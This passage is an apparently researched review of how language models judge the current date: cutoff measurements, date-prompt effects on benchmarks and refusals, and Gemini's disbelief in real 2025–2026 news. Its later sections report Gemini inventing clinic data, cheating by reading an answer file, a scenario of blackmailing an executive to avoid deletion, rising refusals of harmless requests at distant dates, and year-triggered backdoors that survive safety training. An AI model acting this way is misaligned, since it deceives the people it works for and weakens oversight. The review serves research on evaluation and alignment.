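van Adrichem and colleagues then looked for the parts of OLMo 2 7B that produce each year. At every layer, the network represents each token by a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They searched for a single direction in this space that controls the tense. The test of a candidate direction has four steps:

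1. Run the model on two prompts with different years, such as "In 1850, there" and "In 2300, there".
2. At one layer, record how far the activations for each year lie along the direction.
3. Run the 1850 prompt again, but replace its value along that direction with the value from the 2300 prompt. Leave everything else unchanged.
4. See whether the next word changes from "was" to "will".

The researchers used an algorithm to adjust the direction on 20,480 pairs of prompts until the swap worked as often as possible, then tested the direction on 1,024 other pairs. They found directions that worked at the year's last token from layer 4 to layer 22 of the network's 32.

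Several controls make a lucky result unlikely. Swapping along a random direction gave the right tense for 14% of the pairs, the share that needed no change. The same search in a network with random weights never succeeded. Values taken from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed. Values taken from numbers in sums, such as 1789, worked more than 90% of the time in some early layers but rarely in the late ones. In the early layers, the direction seems to respond to any number that resembles a year, and only later layers separate dates from other numbers.

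This direction encodes the tense that goes with the year in the prompt. The experiment didn't find a place where the network stores "2024" as the present. The associative current year is just the point where the tense changes.

For the stated answer, the researchers used a cruder method, setting the output of a few neighbouring layers to zero at one token and measuring how much the model's answer changed. In the tense task, this had the largest effect at the year tokens in early layers and at the final token in late layers, which agrees with the swapping experiment. In the stated-year task, the tokens and layers that mattered differed between wordings such as "Current year:" and "What is the current year?". The first token often had the greatest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models commonly attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, so this probably reveals little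 about how they process dates.

The researchers conclude that different mechanisms produce the two years. Their evidence for a shared direction in the tense task is strong, but their evidence against any consistent pathway for the stated answer is weaker. They did not run the swapping experiment there, since a question like "What is the current year?" contains no year to swap, and their other methods may have missed a mechanism. The conclusion does fit another of their results, that a date in the prompt readily changes the stated year but barely affects the tense.

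### Declared, claimed and measured cutoffs

Asking a model for its training cutoff works no better than asking it for the year. Pęzik and colleagues collected three kinds of date for each model in their November 2025 benchmark: the cutoff the developer declared, the cutoff the model gave when asked, and the dates of breaks in its scores on news questions. The table's last column gives the latest break.

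| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own claim | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | January 2025 |
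| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |

Developers had declared a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Seventeen of those 23 models gave an earlier cutoff than their developer did, and the other six gave the same one. The median answer was nine months early.

Four of the six matches are Llama models. Meta's template for Llama 3.2 writes the cutoff into the prompt, and if these models' templates do the same, the models may have been repeating it. A model can also repeat a wrong date from its prompt. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.4 gives its cutoff as June 2024 because a built-in system prompt contains that date. Another user got the model to produce news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. These reports are informal, but they show why a model's stated cutoff may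 not reflect what it learned.

The cutoff date GPT-OSS-120B gives is almost three years too early. September 2021 was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and the web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT gives that date. A newer model trained on these conversations might have learned to give the same date. Claude 3 Opus, which gave 2021 when its real cutoff was August 2023, may be another case.

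Measured cutoffs can also be misleading, because a model that refuses to discuss anything after its official cutoff scores badly on later news whether or not it learned any. Grok-4's refusals rose from 6.5% of questions before its breaks to 77% after them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about any event from November 2023 onward. When the researchers wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave information about Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 15 November meeting, which had been announced only a week before it took place. The paper concludes that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff.

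GPT-OSS-120B has the opposite discrepancy, as its score drops sharply ten months before the date OpenAI declared. Even before the drop it averaged only 0.72 out of 2, so its training may well have included later news that it didn't learn well enough to answer questions about.

### Why models guess too early

Models probably guess too early a date because a training collection has relatively little text about its last months, which people will keep writing about for years. Suppose half of all the text about a given month appears during that month and the rest appears evenly over the next four years. A collection that closes at the end of December 2023 then holds all of the text about December 2019, 62.5% of the text about December 2022 and half of the text about December 2023. If the months were equally eventful, the collection would contain half as much text about December 2023 as about December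 2019.

A model that treated the period best covered by its training data as the present would therefore guess a date well before its cutoff. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in answers to factual questions. They used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023, then compared models' answers with the correct answers for each year. Llama 2's answers fit 2019 best, although its cutoff is September 2022.

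The model had also learned some of the newer facts. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers that were correct in 2022, its score on *other* questions, measured against the 2022 answers, rose by up to 62%. The questions didn't mention a date. Fine-tuning on one set of facts could hardly have taught the model the answers to unrelated questions, so it must have made the model more likely to use recent knowledge it already had. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recent years appear less often in the pre-training data, though they did not examine the data.

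van Adrichem and colleagues got a similar result by asking OLMo 2 for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the latest Summer Olympics or the newest British prime minister. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of prompts. For 81% they gave a real but older answer, and for the rest they gave one that had never been correct. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer more than half of the questions.

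A model should therefore be expected to know little about the last few months before its cutoff. If its knowledge of events thins out during the first half of 2023, its cutoff is probably late 2023 or even 2024. A good estimate of the cutoff has to be later than the point where the thinning becomes noticeable.

### The best guess without a clock

Even a model with a perfect estimate of its cutoff would be wrong to give that date as today's. Let *g* be the number of months from cutoff to release and *s* the number of months in service. If people use the model evenly throughout its service, the average date of use is

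cutoff + *g* + *s*/2.

If a model is released 8 months after its training cutoff and used for 12 months, the current date while it is in use will be between 8 and 20 months after the cutoff, and on average 8 + 6 = 14 months after it. A model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026 should therefore guess that it is late August 2027.

The best guess for the year depends on the month of the cutoff. If a model's data ends in December 2025, then under the same assumptions people use it from September 2026 to August 2027. Four of those months fall in 2026 and eight in 2027, so 2027 is twice as likely and the model should say 2027, two calendar years after its cutoff year. OLMo 2 answers with its cutoff year, which in this example has a probability of zero.

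The gap between a model's declared cutoff and its release varies a good deal. In the dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected, it is about four months for Claude Sonnet 4, seven for Llama 3.1 70B and a year for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of only two months, so if it were in service for twelve months, its average date of use would be eight months after the cutoff. For Claude Opus 3, which came out six months after its cutoff and was retired 22 months after release, the formula gives 17 months. Many people move to a newer model when one appears, which makes the average date earlier than it would be if use were even. People who keep running open-weight models for years make it later. A model also can't infer the gap from its cutoff alone. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both have training data up to January 2026, so the one released later had a longer gap.

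Anything in the prompt that postdates the cutoff should change the model's estimate of the current date. Suppose the estimated range is 8 to 20 months after the cutoff, and a user mentions an event that the model can place at month 14. The present can't be earlier than that, so the range narrows to 14 to 20 months and its midpoint becomes 17. Since people mostly talk about recent events, the true date is probably closer to month 14 than to month 20.

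Training a model to give the right date runs into the problem of the missing future again. With an 8-month gap, the true date during training is at most 8 months after the cutoff. Rewarding the model for giving that date would teach it to guess about half a year or more too early for the average user. Developers therefore have to reward the date when people are expected to use the model, even though that date is wrong during training.

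Developers' published guidance from 2026 mostly gives models the dates so that they don't have to guess. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers the Claude website and mobile apps, gives the model its reliable cutoff (the end of June 2026) and the current date and time. Anthropic instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. It also tells the model that it often cannot know whether something happened after its cutoff, and that it should suggest a web search for anything that may have changed.

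Google's *Prompt design strategies* leaves this step to developers who build on its models. For Gemini 3 Flash, it recommends adding system instructions that state the January 2025 knowledge cutoff, require search queries to follow the supplied date, and include the reminder "Remember it is 2026 this year." The reminder suggests that giving the date once was not always enough, and some models do reject the date they are given. Neither company's instructions include a rule for estimating the date when nobody supplies it. Developers also have to update Google's reminder by hand, or it will give the wrong year from 1 January 2027.

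## How the date in a prompt changes a model's behaviour

Putting a year in the system prompt changed the year a model stated for up to 94.6% of the years that van Adrichem and colleagues tried, but changed its verb tenses for only 1.7%. In 2026, two research groups found that the date line also changes answers to requests unrelated to the date, in every model they tested. This matters more because most requests are unrelated to the date, but at realistic dates the changes look almost entirely like noise.

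### The same questions on different days

Zahran and colleagues ran six open models on 96 items from each of four standard tests, changing only the date line. MMLU has multiple-choice questions (here on algebra, anatomy, astronomy and business ethics), GSM8K has school maths problems, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs. IFEval gives instructions that software can check, such as writing a reply without commas. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a second run with the same date reproduced every answer. Any change in the answers when the date changed was therefore caused by the date.

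One study scored each model under nine dates from 2024 to 2026 and compared the results for every pair of dates. In the median combination of model and test, changing the date switched 6.6% of items between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. Changing only the batch size, the number of prompts the computer processes together, switched 4.2%. Batch size affects a model's answers through rounding errors, so moving the date by a day affects these models about as much as a change in rounding does.

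The table gives each model's average over the four tests, in percent.

| Model | Items switched, two dates in 2024–2026 | Items switched, one day apart | Items switched, new batch size | Answers with any change in wording, two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 68 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 69 |
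| Mistral-24B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 81 |

For the last four models, outputs differ as much between dates a day apart as between dates months or years apart. A model that responded to what the date means would probably give more similar outputs for 10 and 11 February than for 2024 and 2026. The two Llama models' outputs do differ less between dates a day apart, and they depend mainly on the month.

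One question was to find the zeros of *x*² + 1 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With the date 12 February 2025 in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B correctly found that *x* = 1 is a zero. When the date was 10 February 2025, it wrote that 1² + 1 is 2, which is not 0, and concluded there are no zeros.

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with each date of 2024 in the prompt and found that the answers that changed were mostly ones to which the model gave a low probability. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to the answers that stayed the same for every date and 42% to those that changed. When two answers have nearly equal probabilities, any change earlier in the prompt can affect which one the model gives. Step-by-step reasoning makes answers less stable, because a different word near the start of the reasoning can lead to a different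 argument.

The date also seems to affect the model no more than other changes to the prompt do. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, accuracy varied as much across six wordings of the system prompt as it did across dates, and changing the user's stated location had a similar effect.

### Telling noise from a systematic change

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a new date switches 66 of them. If each switch is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the net change in the score is a sum of 66 terms, each +1 or −1. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is

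√66 ≈ 8 items.

A shift of 16 items, or 1.6 points, is therefore about two standard deviations. Chance alone produces a shift at least that large in about one comparison in fifteen. Such a shift is weak evidence of a real effect, particularly if someone tried many dates and reported the one with the largest shift.

The measured changes in score are about as large as random switching would produce. If a share *c* of *n* items switches at random, the standard deviation of the change in score is √(*c*/*n*). With 96 items and *c* = 6.6%, that is 2.6 points, and the average size of a random change is about 2.1 points. Zahran and colleagues measured a median of 2.3. For SmolLM3 on HumanEval, where 20.5% of items switch, the formula predicts an average change of 3.7 points, and the measured change was 3.5.

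By the same formula, a 96-item test with this much switching has an 80% chance of detecting a real loss at the usual 5% threshold only if the loss is at least about 7 points. Detecting a one-point loss as reliably would take about 5,200 items. These experiments therefore can't rule out small systematic effects in a single model.

A systematic effect should also repeat across tests or models. Using the multiple-choice results, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked whether accuracy rose or fell as the prompt date moved through 2024, and whether the dates that raised accuracy were the same across tests and across models. The typical correlation was about zero in each case, and a date moved two scores in the same direction 51% of the time. A few individual combinations showed a trend over the year, with correlations from −0.40 to 0.53. Dates in the same month share most of their text, so a few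 unusual months might explain these trends.

Their largest figure, 14 points on GSM8K for GPT-OSS-120B, is the gap between the best and worst dates of the year. Choosing the extremes of 366 runs makes ordinary noise look large. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the best and worst dates are 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation across dates is only about half a point.

Zahran and colleagues found one systematic effect at realistic dates, in a monitor rather than in the model's answers. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts from Llama-3.2-3B's internal activations and set the alarm threshold using a single date. One type of probe missed 2.4% of harmful prompts at that date and 3.7% to 4.4% at eight dates in mid-December and mid-January, chosen because they changed the model's output most. The rise was statistically significant, but the eight dates fall in two short periods of the calendar,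 so they are far from eight independent results.

Hosted models are harder to test because the company running them controls the hidden prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days in December 2025, and its accuracy on a set of 198 difficult science questions varied by up to 4 percentage points, or about eight questions. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, so the researchers attribute the variation to the date, but the company could also have changed something else overnight.

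*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a temporary shift in Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. The researchers asked the model for its knowledge cutoff every day. On six days in September it usually gave the end of August 2026 instead of January, and on those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated proposed reforms as having smaller effects. The date changes every day, so it is a poor explanation for a temporary shift. A different model version or hidden prompt is more likely.

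### Dates far from the present

Zahran and colleagues also searched the millions of possible date lines for the ones that disturbed each model most, then measured the damage on items they had not used in the search. The last column of the table below is the net loss divided by the square root of the number of switches, as in the calculation above. Because the researchers checked 24 combinations of model and test, a result needed to reach about 3.1 standard deviations to count as significant.

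| Model, test and date | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss in points | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, IFEval, 2 February 2024 | 22 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B, IFEval, 31 December 2016 | 23 | 8 | 15.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval, 28 September 1963 | 24 | 4 | 20.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU, 25 February 1941 | 19 | 1 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K, 1 May 1342 | 29 | 2 | 28.1 | 4.8 |
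| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU, 17 January 3846 | 36 | 1 | 36.5 | 5.8 |

Nearly all the Llama answers that switched went from right to wrong, so the losses are clearly not noise. They come mostly from refusals. Of the 36 questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong only when the date was 17 January 3846, 33 had replies that contained refusal wording. Some replies questioned the date itself, which larger models also do when given the real current date. Most of the Llama-3.2-3B refusals that the researchers read were generic, along the lines of "I can't help with that."

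Llama-3.2-3B probably still had the knowledge. With the 1941 date in the prompt, its MMLU score dropped by 18.8 points when it wrote a reply, but by 5.2 points when the researchers took its answer from the probabilities of the answer letters.

Both Llama templates print a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the date, so the researchers tried changing that line for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Cutoff line | MMLU loss at the 1941 date | IFEval loss at the 1963 date |
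|---|---|---|
| December 2023, as supplied | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Changed to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Changed to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

Deleting the line removed most of the loss, so the model was responding partly to the combination of the two dates. The contradiction of a present date that comes before the cutoff doesn't seem to fully explain the loss. Changing the cutoff to 1900 removed the contradiction and most of the loss, but changing it to 3000 kept the contradiction and still reduced the loss considerably. Llama-3.1-8B also did worst at a date long after its cutoff, where there is no such contradiction.

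The day and month in the prompt matter as well as the year. Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, but gained one point when it gave 14 July 3846. With the day held at 14 July, the model lost no more than 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K for any of about 50 years between 1 and 9999. Llama-3.2-3B was more sensitive to the year, losing between 5 and 21 points on IFEval for years from 1800 to 1990, but it also did much worse on some days of 1963 than on others.

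The other four models had no significant losses in accuracy, although their templates also print a cutoff. The largest drop was 15.6 points for gpt-oss-20B, mostly because the model got stuck in loops and never gave a final answer. For the remaining three, none of the dates chosen for lowering accuracy lowered it by more than 4.2 points. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, also compared IFEval answers without being told which date produced them. It chose the answer from the ordinary date in 83% and 85% of its clear verdicts for the two Llama models. For the other four, the figure was between 38% and 61%, with no significant difference from an even split for any of them.

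The dates a broken clock might show, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, affected all six models' accuracy much as random dates did. Running Llama-3.2-3B on a machine with a dead clock battery would probably not noticeably change its benchmark scores.

### Refusals, effort and honesty in a stated future year

Developers would most like to know whether a model becomes less honest, less careful or less willing to refuse dangerous requests when the prompt says 2030 or 2040. There seem to be no direct tests of this in the 2025 and 2026 literature, but Zahran and colleagues' results cover part of the question.

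The refusal test used 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 100 harmful requests, all given to each of the six models. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often any model refused the harmless requests, but some distant dates did. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9% of the harmless requests at its ordinary date and between 24% and 31% at four distant dates, two of them far in the future. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate rose from 6% to 22% with the 1941 date, and Mistral's from 12% to 24%.

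The researchers' main classifier showed no significant change in refusals of harmful requests at any date, and no model's refusal rate fell by more than 6 points. A second, cruder method, which matches set phrases, showed a significant fall for Mistral at the 1941 and 1963 dates, from 83% to 73%. That disagreement deserves a larger test. At far-future dates, the only clear change in refusals was that one model became too cautious.

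Accuracy is a rough measure of effort, since less effort would produce more wrong answers. The tests of the 14 July date line included every year from 2015 to 2030, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear loss at any of them. Llama-3.2-3B had IFEval losses only at years before 2000. The search for dates that disturb a model also selected seven dates between 3303 and 8870 for SmolLM3, Granite and gpt-oss-20B. The results ranged from a gain of 8.3 points to a loss of 3.1, none of them significant. Because the search selected for disturbance, it had a good chance of revealing any general drop in effort at future dates.

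However, short exam questions give a model little chance to do less work. It could still do less checking on a long software task without scoring lower on MMLU. Answer length differed by 5% to 27% on average between two realistic dates, depending on the model, but those figures don't show whether later dates gave shorter answers.

Neither research group measured honesty, but a direct test would be inexpensive. It could take several thousand questions that sometimes lead models to deceive, run each one with several days in each of 2026, 2030 and 2040, and count how many answers switch from honest to deceptive and how many switch in the other direction. Using several days matters because Llama-3.1-8B's results for 3846 depended so heavily on the day that a tester who tried only 17 January would have wrongly attributed them to the year.

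### Models trained to act on the year

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports that researchers in 2024 trained models to act differently depending on the year in the prompt, and that the models still did so after safety training.

A model can therefore learn such a rule, and standard safety training may not remove it. Someone with access to the training data could add the rule on purpose.

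The researchers deliberately trained the models to follow the date rule, so their success is much weaker evidence about models that nobody has tampered with. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a rule. Kumar also trained a small model to respond to the year, and found no difference between years in the original model. A result from one small model and one behaviour is little evidence of how common such rules are.

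The date-line experiments are a better guide here because their models had only their developers' usual training. A model that had learned to behave badly from a certain year onward should do so on every day of that year, but Llama-3.1-8B's refusals don't follow that pattern. Its sensitivity to the date looks like an accidental response to particular strings of text, and the other models are even less sensitive. But these experiments changed only the stated date, so they could not have revealed a rule triggered by real events from later years. Training cannot exclude such a rule either.

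## When a model takes the real present for fiction

It is sensible for a model to question a date line of 3846, but Google's Gemini models have also questioned the correct date and genuine news that supported it. Date disbelief is when a model treats the true present as fictional, simulated or mistaken. It differs from not knowing the year because it can persist after someone supplies the date and evidence for it. A developer who wants to know how a model will act on real evidence from 2030 therefore has to consider that the model may treat that evidence as fake.

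### Gemini 3 and the news

In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* gives a full account. Karpathy told the model the date, and it insisted that the year was 2024. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it also described the "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake.

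Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once it was on, Gemini 3 confirmed the headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologised. Its reply attributed the error to pre-training data that ended in 2024. Models' statements about their own cutoffs are often wrong, but this one is close to the January 2025 cutoff Google gives for Gemini 3 Flash.

An old cutoff explains why Gemini 3 guessed 2024, but not why it rejected the articles. Bayes' rule suggests a reason. Ten consistent articles about 2025 could be real, or a hoaxer could have made them with a text generator, so the conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. Practically every document in pre-training data that is dated after the cutoff is a forecast, a story or an error, while most such documents that a model sees in use are genuine.

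Suppose a set of articles is 20 times as likely to appear if the date is real as if it is fake. A model that starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the date is real ends with odds of 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If it starts with odds of 99 to 1, it ends with 1,980 to 1. Nobody has shown that Gemini calculates anything like this, but a model that carried the frequencies in its training data over into use would mistake a real date for a fake one.

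A model with a search tool can still mistake the present for fiction. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, from 12 February 2026. When asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning dismissed search results about a second Trump term as satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the leading language models, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative.

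A third question was about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. Gemini's reasoning called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that someone was testing its ability to handle future information. It treated the correct date in the prompt as more evidence of this. If a model is almost certain that the year is 2024, a prompt dated February 2026 looks like part of a made-up scenario.

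These are single cases, and people are more likely to publish strange replies than ordinary ones. The blogger also found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after using a lot of time and tokens treating the present as a hypothetical.

Some users of Google's developer forum had worse results. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul described showing Gemini a picture of a log with a 2026 date in January 2026. The model took the date for a bug, tried to fix it and would not accept the changes raoul asked for. The problem is older than Gemini 3. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user reports that in March 2025 Gemini 2.5 called a screenshot of the day's date "hypothetical".

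Similar suspicions appear in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but these were usually correct. In one test, the prompt gave the time as 6 a.m., but an email the model had just sent was timestamped 8 a.m. Gemini suggested in its reasoning that this might be a "simulation artifact". During training, the model sometimes met contradictory or impossible situations, and in one of them it wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Training on such situations could plausibly make a model suspicious of real situations, but the report includes no experiment on this.

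### Fine-tuning the same model on different answers

In June 2026, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models looked for the source of the trait. Its earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compared released Gemini models with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The two groups scored about the same on a range of safety tests, so the team suspected that unwanted traits came more from the example answers than from reinforcement learning. It did not extend this claim to other companies' models.

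The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, measures date disbelief with 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model reads the reasoning and answer in each response and flags the response if either expresses doubt that the year is 2026. The score is the percentage of responses flagged.

The researchers started from Gemini 3 Flash as it was after pre-training. They took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show the trait, and fine-tuned separate copies of Gemini 3 Flash on them. Every copy had the same prompts, but the answers came from different sources:

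- the answers in Olmo's own data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written
- Gemini 3.1 Pro
- Kimi K2.5
- GLM 5.1

The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed date disbelief, but the copy trained on Olmo's data did not. Since the pre-training and the prompts were identical, the answers must have caused most of the difference. The results with Kimi and GLM supported this conclusion, because a copy's score tended to follow the score of the model that wrote its answers.

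This result limits how much of the problem we can attribute to the lack of future dates in pre-training data. Every copy had the same outdated pre-training data, yet some could summarize documents from 2026 without disputing the date. A model can therefore accept dates well past its cutoff if it is fine-tuned to.

The trait passed on only partially, as the copies trained on the answers consistently had lower date disbelief scores than the models that wrote them. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the mix.

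The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from unrelated text when both started training from the same initial weights. They think this explanation is unlikely because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights.

### Why deleting the date examples failed

The obvious remedy is to delete the training examples that involve dates. Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date on 734 of the 10,000 prompts. The researchers tried swapping the answers to these prompts and, separately, removing the prompts, retraining the model each time.

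| The 734 date examples | The other 9,266 examples | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Present, almost unchanged |

Gemini's answers to about 7% of the prompts were thus enough to produce the trait. Replacing those answers prevented it, but removing the same prompts had almost no effect.

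These results are compatible because deleting examples and replacing them have different effects. Olmo's replacement answers train the model to handle a date without doubting it. If the developer deletes the examples instead, the fine-tuning data has no examples of how to respond to a date, so the model must generalize from the other 9,266 answers. Those all come from Gemini, and apparently they are enough to make the model respond to dates as Gemini would.

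Google DeepMind's researchers offer a similar interpretation. They think the behaviour comes most strongly from the date examples but also fits the rest of Gemini's persona, the character its answers imply. On this view, fine-tuning leads a model to become the kind of assistant that would have written all of the answers, including ones it never saw. They also suggest that the model may simply generalize from milder signs of the trait that remain in other answers. They don't know which explanation is right.

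Another comparison makes it less likely that a general suspicion of simulations causes the model's date disbelief. An automated classifier found 2,327 prompts where one of the answers mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping or removing those examples affected date disbelief no more than their number would predict. However, the classifier flagged a surprisingly large share of ordinary prompts, so it may have counted many harmless remarks.

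The researchers call their results preliminary, and they retrained only one Gemini model. The large difference between replacing and deleting the same examples is still good evidence that a developer who wants a model to accept new dates should give it examples of doing so.

### Other models and newer ones

None of this explains how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the trait. According to Google, other reasoning models wrote the reasoning traces used to fine-tune Gemini 3 Pro. If earlier Gemini models were among them, each generation could have learned the doubt from the one before, with the doubted year changing from 2025 to 2026. The forum reports about Gemini 2.5 fit this explanation but don't establish it.

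Date disbelief may not be unique to Gemini. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post quickly checked Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader didn't have the 800 prompts and gave no figures, so the check is only a reason for other companies to test their own models for it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than the model Karpathy tried, still showed date disbelief when the DeepMind team tested it directly. There seem to be no published measurements for Gemini 4. A newer training cutoff may only hide the trait for a while, because a model trained on text from 2026 should accept documents from 2026 as real. A fair test of each new model would use documents written after its cutoff.

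### Does a suspicious model behave better?

Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026) gives evidence against relying on the assumption, common among researchers, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. If that assumption held, date disbelief could be harmless or even useful, because a model that took the real world for a test would behave well everywhere.

The researchers ran Gemini in three sets of artificial situations. In one example from the first set, a clinic's records must be complete before an audit, and the model can invent the missing data. In the second set, it has to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but it can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. In the third set, it can blackmail an executive who is about to delete it. Another model judged whether Gemini acted unethically and whether its reasoning clearly treated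 the situation as contrived.

Gemini's rate of unethical actions was hardly lower in the runs where it clearly recognized that the situation was contrived. It avoided such actions when it suspected a trap, took fewer when it suspected a safety test, and took more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing along with a simulation. One trace in the simulation group reads, "Or I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation".

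This evidence is correlational. An obvious moral choice may make a scenario look like a safety test and also make good behaviour easier, in which case the suspicion itself might have no effect on behaviour.

*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect. It measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a sentence telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The bias fell greatly. However, being told this by the user is different from privately guessing that the news is fake.

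*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, also contains mixed evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected an evaluation, and in 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), about a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, separates two kinds of awareness because they can skew test results in opposite directions. A test can exaggerate the danger if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated and behaves worse than it would in real use, or understate the danger if the model recognizes an alignment test and behaves better.

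Gemini's doubts about the news mostly resemble the kinds of suspicion that accompanied worse behaviour. The published extracts from its February 2026 traces include references to satire, a fictional setting, a request for predictions and a test of its ability to handle future information, but none to a test of its ethics. An agent that treats a real payment or patient's record as fiction might handle it less carefully. This is only an inference, as nobody seems to have compared how a model behaves when it doubts the date with how it behaves when it doesn't.

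### Could fake futures teach a model to doubt real ones?

Developers might prepare a model for later years by training it on many documents about invented future events. If the model can distinguish these documents from real ones, it might learn that evidence from after its cutoff is usually fake. It would then apply this pattern in deployment, where most such evidence is real. In the earlier example, this would amount to training the model to start with odds of 1 to 99.

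No published experiment appears to have tested this. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Karpathy's experience as an example of the harm a wrong sense of time can do. They fine-tuned models on data with shifted years and measured which year the models took to be current, but they did not measure whether the models doubted real news.

The DeepMind study suggests that the result would depend heavily on the answers paired with the invented documents. If those answers come from a model that doubts future dates, the new model will probably learn to doubt them too. Answers that treat each document as genuine could have the opposite effect, even if the documents are unconvincing, because fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the answers. The risk of the model learning to doubt dates may be greater in reinforcement learning, where it has no example answers showing how to treat the date and may score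 better by noticing that a situation is artificial.

The experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on invented future documents with accepting answers, another on the same documents with doubting answers, and a third on none of these documents. They could then ask each copy to summarize real documents from after its cutoff, as the DeepMind team did. With 800 prompts per copy, a rise in disbelief from 10% to 15% would be about three standard errors, which is enough to detect. They would need to repeat each training run several times, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

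The test should also include some forged documents. A model that accepted every date would score perfectly on real news, but anyone could convince it that the year was 2040.

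## Why a made-up future can be told from a real one

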